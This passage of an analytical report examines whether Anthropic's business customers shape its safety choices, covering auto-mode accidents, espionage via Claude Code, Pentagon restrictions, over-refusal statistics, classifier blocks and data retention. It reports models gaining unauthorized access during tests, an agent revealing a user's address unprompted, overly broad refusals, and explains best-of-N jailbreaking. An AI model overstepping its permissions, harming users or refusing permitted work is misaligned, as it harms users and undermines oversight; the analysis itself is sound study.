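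These percentages don't show how often accidents happen, because they cover only flagged sessions. The comparison could reverse. For example, if the safety systems flagged 1% of sessions with manual approval and 3% of sessions in auto mode, serious harm would occur in about 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Anthropic would need to publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode to settle this.

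Anthropic's own engineers also came close to accidents. Auto mode stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public website after an upload to the company's own storage failed. In another case, it blocked commands that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of chips.

In accidents of this kind, the agent makes the mistake, but the customer and the seller both decide how much damage it can do before anyone notices. Sales pressure plays a part, because Anthropic offers unattended work as a benefit. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* noted when auto mode launched that users had already begun bypassing the checks. Individuals tire of prompts just as employees do. Anthropic removed the prompts as much for users' convenience as for business revenue, and on its evidence the replacement was probably safer than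 what many people were already doing.

### Espionage with Claude Code

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. A small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic described the episode again in its prospectus.

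An outside attacker caused the incident, and spies would be interested in any capable agent, whether its maker sold mainly to businesses or to the public. But spies benefit from the same ability that customers pay for, which is carrying out a long job with little help. The spies' targets had no say in how much autonomy Anthropic gave its product, and may never have been its customers.

Sales practices could make such misuse easier even if they didn't cause this campaign. Anthropic told investors that the way it verifies customers depends on how they access its models, which may limit its ability to keep out malicious users. Strict identity checks would drive away some legitimate customers and slow down others, so commercial interest conflicts with preventing misuse here.

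### Unauthorized access during tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. The immediate cause was the way staff and contractors set up and contained experiments. No customer was waiting for the agent to finish. Pressure to release models quickly might make careless testing more likely, but a company that depends on consumers would face that pressure too. Anthropic later paused some of its training.

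The episode is still relevant to agents that customers use. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that models may act against a user's intentions, for instance by accessing other organizations' systems, and that the consequences could worsen as models gain autonomy, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School told CBS that the company was asking investors to fund "a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. A customer's permission settings can limit which systems an agent reaches, but they were not designed to correct a model that pursues a goal by means its user would have forbidden. Auto mode's classifier does check for some of these actions, which is one reason its error rate matters for more than programmers' convenience.

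### Controls that companies demand

Defenders of business sales can reasonably argue that an employer will insist on permissions, limits and logs of what an agent did, because the employer is harmed when the agent deletes its data or leaks its code. Selling to employers then gives a developer both the money and a motive to build safeguards that individual users might never request.

The controls Anthropic has shipped support much of this. An administrator can set the default permission mode for a whole organization, turn auto mode off, or add "hard deny" rules, which auto mode enforces even when an employee asks for the forbidden action. The classifier also checks whether code is about to go to a public, private or trusted destination, which matters to a company with trade secrets. An employee can get around the built-in ban on sending secrets outside by leaving auto mode or running the command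 herself. Anthropic's description of these controls covers permissions and limits but not logs.

Gusto, which sells payroll software, adopted auto mode because its engineers, tired of prompts, were bypassing the checks entirely. The classifier has refused an action in about a tenth of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. An employer with something to lose chose more protection than its staff had been choosing. Safeguards were also common in Anthropic's earlier study, where 80% of actions through the API came from agents that appeared to have at least one.

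Anthropic no longer charges Claude Code subscribers for the tokens that the classifier uses, and it plans to drop the charge for API and cloud customers too. The charge gives customers a reason to switch the safeguard off to save money.

But companies also pay for these controls because they allow freer use of agents. Garner Health, an American health company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees so that it no longer had to maintain lists of permitted commands. A check that protected people outside the company but only slowed the agent down would be harder to sell. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, which takes customers time.

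Anthropic might have built auto mode even without business customers. Auto mode is the default for Anthropic's own staff, so the same classifier protects the company's own code and computers. Many individual subscribers were also bypassing the prompts and needed something better. The administrators' settings are clearer evidence that selling to employers leads to safeguards, because an individual subscriber would have no use for them.

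### Agents for consumers

Consumer companies sell autonomous agents too. OpenAI, which has far more consumers than Anthropic, offers both an automatic review mode and a full-access mode in Codex. Meta, which earns its money mainly from advertising, launched its Muse agent in September 2026, and the agent reached the top of Apple's App Store within days. The New Republic describes a report that Muse, without telling a user, accepted a low offer for an item he was selling on Facebook Marketplace and gave the buyer his home address. The magazine also cites reports that large American banks were finding unauthorized AI agents inside customers' accounts.

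Agents that shop, sell or answer messages, like agents that fix software overnight, are useful because they free their owners to do other things. An advertising company has a further reason to encourage people to delegate such tasks, since an agent that handles purchases could influence where they spend their money. The Muse user had no administrator to forbid the agent from sharing his address, and no company security team to test it before he used it. He depended on Meta to choose safe settings, and would learn whether it had done so only after the agent had acted.

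## Cursor, GitHub Copilot and dependence on a few large customers

Anthropic loses $20 a month when a Claude Pro subscriber cancels, but its largest business customers each pay hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so losing one would noticeably reduce its revenue. Critics of Anthropic's argument worry that a customer of that size could bargain over safeguards as well as prices.

### How concentrated the revenue has been

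In August 2025, VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* reported that two programming tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, brought in about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in annualized revenue. Cursor is a code editor made by the start-up Anysphere, and GitHub Copilot belongs to Microsoft. Both let programmers choose among models from several developers.

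VentureBeat named the two customers, citing people familiar with the matter. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI is more cautious. Its article *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026) says that The Information reported the $1.2 billion without confirming who the customers were, and that some investors guessed Cursor and GitHub Copilot. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, an article in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, also calls Cursor Anthropic's largest customer.

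Anthropic's own figures came a year later and didn't name the customers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that two customers each supplied 12% of revenue in 2025, or about $550 million each. Their combined $1.1 billion is close to the sum in the earlier report, which makes Cursor and GitHub Copilot plausible candidates but doesn't confirm that they were the two customers.

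Financial Express reports that no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the five largest together supplied about 25%. According to Sacra, customers outside the top five generated 79% of third-quarter revenue, leaving 21% for the top five.

| Period | Largest customers | Share of revenue | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, annual rate | Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to unnamed sources | 30% | $1.2 billion |
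| 2025 | Two unnamed customers | 24% | $1.1 billion |
| January to September 2026 | Five unnamed customers | 25% | $8.3 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Five unnamed customers | 21% | $3.6 billion |

If the same five companies led throughout 2026, they must have supplied about 29% of revenue in the first half of the year for their nine-month share to be 25%, so their share was falling quickly. The amounts they paid were not falling, and in the third quarter the five paid about $700 million each on average, more than either of the two largest customers had paid in all of 2025.

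Anthropic's customer base has also broadened. About 250 customers each paid it at least $10 million in the year to September. But the company told investors that it expects to keep relying on a limited number of customers, and that the share of some of them may grow.

### The cloud companies

When a business buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) report in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* that these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

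Anthropic sets the prices and has its own contracts with the businesses that use Claude, so the 48% doesn't mean that three buyers account for half of its income. If a cloud company stopped offering Claude, Anthropic would lose some of those customers, but others would find another way to buy it.

The cloud companies have other sources of influence. They collect much of Anthropic's money, including 60% of the $909 million that customers owed it at the end of 2025, according to Reuters. They also charge large fees, which Reuters calculated at about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. Their cut may have grown since. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion, about a third of the $7.8 billion it sold through the clouds, although some of those fees went to other partners.

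Anthropic also depends on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for computing. It has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, and it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Its commitment to Google was $114.5 billion in the October filing and about $121.3 billion in the November amendment. All three companies have AI models or investments that compete with Claude. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that they could favour their own models.

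Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, are major shareholders too. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) puts Amazon's stake at close to 11% and Alphabet's at nearly 10%, worth about $159 billion and $149 billion at the offer price. Both hold non-voting shares, so they can't vote to replace Anthropic's directors. The stakes also give them a reason to want Anthropic to do well, since pushing Claude aside to sell more of their own models would reduce the value of their investments.

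### What losing two customers would cost

Five customers that together provide 25% of revenue average 5% each. At that average, two of them accounted for about $1.16 billion of Anthropic's $11.56 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which is more than the quarter's operating profit of $974 million. If both had left at the start of the quarter and costs had stayed the same, Anthropic would have made an operating loss of about $180 million.

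In practice some costs would fall, because the two customers would no longer be using Anthropic's computers. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter. If half of this went on serving customers, and the two departing ones used 10% of that half, in line with their share of revenue, then serving them cost about $278 million. The net effect of losing them would depend on what Anthropic could do with the machines.

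| What happens to the machines | Money saved or replaced | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| They stand idle, and Anthropic still pays for them | $0 | −$182 million |
| Anthropic stops paying for them | $278 million | +$96 million |
| Other customers use them at the same price | $1,156 million | +$974 million |

Anthropic would also save about $185 million in fees, at the 2025 rate, if the customers had bought through a cloud company. The two might also have used more than their share of computing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices, partly due to contractual discounts, reduced revenue by $600 million between the second and third quarters. If the biggest buyers get the biggest discounts, Anthropic earns less profit on each dollar they spend.

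The average of 5% may also understate the risk, because one of the five customers could supply almost 10% of revenue. Losing that customer would then do about as much damage as losing two does in the example.

Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Losing an average top-five customer, with costs unchanged, would have more than doubled that loss. The company could have afforded this, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it completed a share sale on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Losing a large customer could spoil a quarter's results and alarm investors, but it couldn't put Anthropic out of business.

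### When a large buyer gains influence

A buyer's influence depends more on how much each side would lose if the deal ended than on the buyer's share of revenue. A customer that supplies 5% of revenue has a strong position if Anthropic can't replace it, but a weak one if other customers are waiting for the same computing capacity.

Computing capacity has recently been scarce, which gives large customers less leverage. If a big customer had left in the third quarter, Anthropic could have bought less of the expensive short-term computing it needed.

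This will change if Anthropic's new data centres open faster than demand grows. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term commitments, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, slightly more than in the early November filing, with about half due by the end of 2030. Sacra reports that customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September. Most customers pay for what they use without promising to use more, so the gap does not imply future losses. But if Anthropic had idle machines, a buyer willing to commit to several billion dollars a year could ask for a lot in return.

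A customer's bargaining power depends on its own alternatives as much as the seller's. VentureBeat thought Cursor and GitHub Copilot could switch suppliers fairly easily, and at the time Claude Opus 4 cost roughly seven times as much as OpenAI's new GPT-5 for some tasks. Ordinary employers may find it harder to switch. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* cites a poll of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, in which 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. Executives in that position are unlikely to threaten to leave over a safeguard they dislike.

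Anthropic's own products further weaken the bargaining position of some of its biggest buyers. Claude Code competes with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, so if either tool dropped Claude, some of its users would probably switch to Claude Code, and Anthropic would keep part of their spending. But competition also gives those buyers a reason to look elsewhere. Cursor built one of its own models, Composer 2.5, on a freely available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. The risk of losing Spellbook's business did not keep Anthropic out of its market, though Spellbook was probably too small a buyer to make Anthropic hesitate.

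### Windsurf in 2025

Anthropic has used its power as a supplier against Windsurf, another programming tool. In June 2025 it restricted Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI's staff had used Claude for internal comparisons before a major launch.

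AI Central attributes both decisions to a term in Anthropic's contracts that bars customers from using its models to build competing ones. This explanation fits OpenAI better than Windsurf, which OpenAI was still only a possible buyer of. More likely, Anthropic did not want to supply a tool that its main rival might soon own.

Anthropic gave up income from Windsurf, a customer in its fastest-growing market. It could do so because demand was strong. Two months later, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's revenue from customers other than its two largest had grown more than elevenfold in a year. Windsurf doesn't seem to have been one of those two, so the case doesn't show how Anthropic would have treated a customer that supplied 12% of its revenue. Anthropic made the decision to protect itself from a competitor, not for safety reasons.

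### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

In 2026 Anthropic faced a similar choice over Cursor, with much more money at stake. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had merged in February with xAI, which makes the Grok models. In April it obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, and the purchase closed in August. Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had helped to build. So one of Anthropic's largest customers, by some accounts the largest, belonged to a rival developer.

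Anthropic responded by promising more computing power for Claude in Cursor, which it called a trusted partner. It had earlier cut the computing power it gave Windsurf for Claude, when a rival was only considering buying Windsurf.

Cursor's size is one possible reason for the difference, and Anthropic's need for SpaceX as a supplier is another. According to the prospectus, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX's AI business, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity in December 2026. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

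The payments in the other direction are much smaller. Since no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue, Cursor can't have paid Anthropic more than about $3.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and it may have paid far less. The contract for SpaceX's computers is also easy to end. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that, according to SpaceX's prospectus, an earlier and smaller version of the deal let either side cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic would find it harder to replace that many machines in three months than to replace Cursor's payments. If SpaceX has influence over Anthropic, most of it probably comes from supplying computers, which a developer with only consumer customers would need just as badly.

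A simpler explanation is also possible: Anthropic earns money when programmers use Claude in Cursor, and OpenAI had just announced that it was leaving Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It also wrote that it usually relies on custom contracts with large partners to make sure they follow its rules and use its models safely at scale.

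OpenAI therefore turned away a large buyer partly on grounds of oversight. It is hard to know how much oversight counted in the decision, because Musk had sued OpenAI over its conversion to a for-profit company and SpaceX now competed with it in both models and programming tools. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic, so Cursor had little reason to make concessions to keep them. He didn't say how much Cursor paid OpenAI, so it is unclear how much income OpenAI was willing to lose.

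### Whether a customer has changed a safety decision

None of the reporting on these relationships documents a large commercial customer persuading Anthropic or another leading developer to change a safety decision, for example by weakening a safeguard or releasing a model before testing was complete. The commercial disputes were about price, competition and access. The Pentagon did dispute Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude, but a government can put pressure on a supplier in ways that companies can't.

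This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Contracts between AI companies and their largest customers are confidential, and the public doesn't know who most of those customers are. A buyer also may not need to ask for anything, because managers who know that one company supplies 5% of revenue may avoid a rule that would annoy it. In that case there would be no record of a request.

This influence would be easiest to overlook in enforcement. Together, the customers Anthropic found breaking its rules in 2026 supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue, while its top five customers supplied about 5% each on average. Suspending one customer of that size would cost Anthropic nearly as much as losing every known violator, and the person deciding how long to investigate before acting would know it. Anthropic could show that it treats large customers like the rest by publishing how long its investigations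 take for accounts of different sizes and whether any customer is exempt from its usage policy.

A large buyer, such as a bank that supplied 5% of a developer's revenue, could also insist on stricter controls than a smaller customer could, though mostly to protect its own data and software.

A company without large customers can still face pressure from many small ones. In the clearest documented case of customers reversing a decision relevant to safety, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers who disliked GPT-5, although each subscriber supplied only a tiny fraction of the company's income.

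## Customers who want fewer restrictions

The clearest demand for looser limits on Claude came from the US Department of Defense, which told Anthropic in early 2026 to remove two restrictions from its contracts or lose the work. Ordinary business customers have since asked for smaller changes, mostly fewer blocked questions and more control over their data, and Anthropic has agreed to much of this.

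### The Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon already used Claude widely, for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts had never allowed Claude to be used for mass surveillance of people inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 pm on 27 February to drop both prohibitions.

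Amodei refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use". It had threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to force the change under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies for national defence.

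He gave different reasons for the two refusals. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could combine those scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds. He thought they might one day be essential, but that current models were too unreliable to control them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them.

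Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. The two sides were therefore arguing over who sets the limits and, as Fortune (2026) suggested, over what "autonomous" and "surveillance" mean in practice. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the Pentagon's last compromise wording would have let it ignore the safeguards whenever it liked.

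President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI at about the same time. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. Companies that work for the Pentagon could no longer use Claude in that work.

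### The lawsuits

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the first, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

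The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the courts differed. The appeals court held that the second law covers any reasonable concern about a supplier, even one with no hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought it required malice, as the first law does. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a federal agency. The government also told the court that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use, but Amodei had written in February that the company never objected to particular operations.

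Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court counted Claude's refusals as evidence of risk even though Anthropic later resolved them. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the court the ruling could discourage developers from keeping safeguards at all.

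Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it agrees, the second designation stands.

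On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two Amodei describes, and the men may have been talking about different documents.

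### What the refusal cost

According to Anthropic's prospectus, government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, which is under $350 million based on thezvi's figure of $35 billion for the year to September. The company's five largest customers paid an average of about $1.7 billion each in the first nine months of 2026. Refusing the Pentagon therefore put far less revenue directly at risk than refusing one of those customers would have.

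Anthropic said in court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars of business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. That is the company's own estimate, and it has reason to make the figure large because it is suing the government. Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that the dispute may lead other customers to delay purchases or ask for more protection in their contracts, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

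Anthropic knew about the threat of a designation when it refused, so the case is good evidence that its leaders will accept losses to keep some limits. The case is much weaker evidence about how the company would treat a bank or a software maker, which can switch to another supplier but can't forbid other companies to use Claude. Anthropic's reliance on business revenue did not create the pressure, since the Pentagon also did business with OpenAI, which has many more consumers.

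### How Anthropic measures over-refusal

Most business customers want Claude to stop refusing harmless requests, not to control weapons. For example, a hospital pharmacist might ask about a fatal dose, or a security engineer might ask how a known attack works. Researchers call refusals of such requests over-refusals.

Anthropic tests for over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests on sensitive subjects and counting how many it refuses. It publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. In the August 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.08%, compared with 0.05% for Opus 4. Both rates are so low that the difference is within the margin of error.

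A developer can sometimes make a model safer without making it noticeably less useful. Opus 4.1 responded badly to 1.24% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, down from 2.73% for Opus 4, and it refused harmless requests almost no more often.

The rate hasn't moved steadily in one direction. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 reported 0.23%, with most of the refusals on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. The next year's cards give a mixed picture:

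| Model | Date of card | Over-refusal | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Higher than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tests in Claude Code | Refused malicious ones much more reliably on the same tests |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Very low | About as good as earlier models |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Among the lowest of recent models | Still refused reliably |
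| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Rare | Somewhat more bad responses than recent models |

Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 became stricter in a product made for programmers, which would be unexpected if customer pressure simply reduced refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorization it could not verify. That result fits the critics' prediction better, but one model is not enough to establish a trend.

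Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site, made Mythos 5.1 handle harmful requests better. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported the same advantage over the API without a system prompt. A company that builds a product on the API writes its own instructions and may leave out the safety ones, so its users could get weaker protection than people who use claude.ai.

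These tests are becoming a poorer guide to what customers experience. An easy test can hardly distinguish between models that refuse only one harmless request in a thousand, and Anthropic included a second, harder set of harmless requests in its card for Opus 4.6. The bigger problem is that, since June 2026, most of the blocking in Anthropic's most capable public model has come from a system separate from the model itself.

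### Blocked questions in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model, but Fable has additional classifiers that check requests about cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier blocks a request, an older, less capable Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The classifiers can therefore block a customer's request that Fable itself would have answered.

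Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic had tuned them conservatively "to release the model both safely and quickly" and expected them to catch harmless requests. This rate can't be compared with the 0.05% for Opus 4, because a session may contain many requests and some of the blocks were justified. But a company with 1,000 sessions a day could have had almost 50 interrupted.

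Complaints came quickly. *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a news report from that week, describes a user who could not get help editing a security architect's résumé and another whose laboratory management software set off the filters. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, wrote that the word "cancer" alone triggered them. Silicon Canals objected that a model sold for scientific research could not explain what a prion (an infectious protein) is without passing the question to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, agreed that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

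Customers also discovered that Anthropic had hidden a restriction in Fable 5, which gave less help to people it classified as developing advanced language models. Anthropic apologized and made the limit visible, according to Fortune (2026), but didn't remove it. The limit protected Anthropic from competitors at least as much as it protected the public, and the complaints made the company more honest about it without making misuse easier.

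Anthropic has since loosened the other safeguards in stages. On 7 August it changed the biology classifiers, which reduced fallbacks by about 85% in its tests (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable could then discuss laboratory results, symptoms and school biology much more freely, but virology and toxicology stayed off limits (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic began to allow all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as it already did with Opus 5.

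Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If biology blocks had stayed at their August level until the November release, about 9% of the original number remained afterward.

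### Removing a harmless refusal or weakening a safeguard

A large drop in blocked requests may be good or bad for safety, depending on which requests now get through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send 100,000 biology questions, 100 of them dangerous, and the classifier blocks 90 of the dangerous ones and 5,000 harmless ones. The developer can block fewer harmless questions in two ways.

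| Change | Harmless questions blocked | Dangerous questions blocked | Fall in all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 90 | – |
| Block only when the classifier is more certain | 1,000 | 60 | 79% |
| Train a more accurate classifier | 1,000 | 90 | 79% |

Customers would be equally pleased with either change, and the headline figure would be the same. But the first change lets 40 dangerous questions through instead of 10, and answering the extra 30 would mostly endanger people other than the buyers.

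The figures for Fable are therefore incomplete without the share of dangerous requests that the classifiers still catch. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, and it found no evidence of a critical way around the Fable 5.1 safeguards. If so, the changes resemble the last row of the table. The examples from August support this, since explaining a blood test doesn't help anyone make a weapon. Letting everyone search code for vulnerabilities is harder to classify, because both defenders and attackers start that way.

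Anthropic does not always give customers what they ask for. Because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than Opus 5, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin in it and accepted that the classifiers would still block some harmless work.

### Looser safeguards for approved customers

Anthropic also serves customers who need the blocked abilities, after checking who they are. It first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, which it runs with the US government. Organizations can now apply through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic had recently expanded both programs when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Approved customers get the same model as Fable users, with fewer blocks in their field.

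A third route needs no such approval. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. The customer benefits from the model's skill at finding weaknesses but cannot make arbitrary requests of the model.

This arrangement answers the complaints better than relaxing the safeguards for everyone. A company testing its own network and a criminal testing someone else's may type identical requests, so a classifier that has only the text can't always tell them apart. A developer that requires an application can at least ask who is making the request and why. Consumers rarely have an employer or a laboratory to vouch for them, so this kind of checking is easier for a developer that sells to organizations.

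Approving customers also creates commercial pressure, because Anthropic earns more from each customer it approves for work that Fable would block, and a large customer it turns down may buy from a competitor. Approval doesn't protect against a dishonest employee or someone who steals a customer's login details. Anthropic says it has seen attackers steal companies' credentials in recent months, and it can detect this only by watching how customers use its models over time.

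### Data retention for Claude Fable 5

Some business customers had zero data retention contracts, under which Anthropic deleted their prompts and Claude's answers instead of storing them. With Fable 5, Anthropic ended this for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that from 9 June 2026 Anthropic would keep all prompts to these models and their answers for 30 days, on every platform. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

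Anthropic needs stored data because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one works. If each version has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. Storing the requests makes it possible to detect that one person is behind them all, which checking each request separately would miss. Spying campaigns and extortion schemes may also consist of many ordinary-looking tasks spread over several accounts.

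Anthropic employees could open a conversation only if the system flagged possible serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A log recorded every such access, and Anthropic promised not to train models on the data.

Many companies objected anyway. A bank or law firm that lets another company store its data may have to notify its clients and rewrite contracts. Legal rules also restrict who may read privileged documents or reports on drug safety. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial, health-care and legal firms could not adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them.

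Metz writes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had acknowledged in a report that its retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI did not follow, and offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. Anthropic has not quantified the sales it lost. thezvi lists the rule among the reasons for the slow third quarter but does not estimate how much it contributed.

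In September Anthropic announced a replacement it had designed with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets a company keep the 30 days of data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of serious misuse and alerts the customer, whose staff investigate. An early version became available on 23 November, four days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

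| Arrangement for business customers | Who holds the data | Who investigates a suspicious pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention, before June 2026 | Nobody | Nobody can examine past conversations |
| June 2026 rule for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Approved Anthropic staff |
| Temporary option for eligible Fable customers | Nobody | Nobody can examine past conversations |
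| New system, from November 2026 | The customer, for 30 days | The customer's staff, after an automated alert |

In the temporary arrangement, Anthropic gave up part of a safeguard to keep customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible companies could use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications until the new system was ready. The classifiers that check each request kept running, and Anthropic could withdraw the option for misuse. But for those companies, Anthropic had suspended the cross-request monitoring that it had called necessary in June. Many large companies objected at once, and a competitor was offering what they wanted, so no single buyer had to threaten to leave.

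The new system restores most of the monitoring and may work better than the original against stolen logins, because a company's own security team knows what its employees normally do. It is weaker if the customer misuses the model. Anthropic receives an alert too, but Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic can't see the related data. An attack spread over several companies' accounts may also be harder to recognize when each company holds only its own part of the record.

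Individual subscribers got no such choice. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to them. They lose some privacy, but Anthropic's staff can still investigate suspicious use of their accounts. With this safeguard, the company now monitors consumers more directly than it monitors its most valuable customers.

### Buyers who want more control

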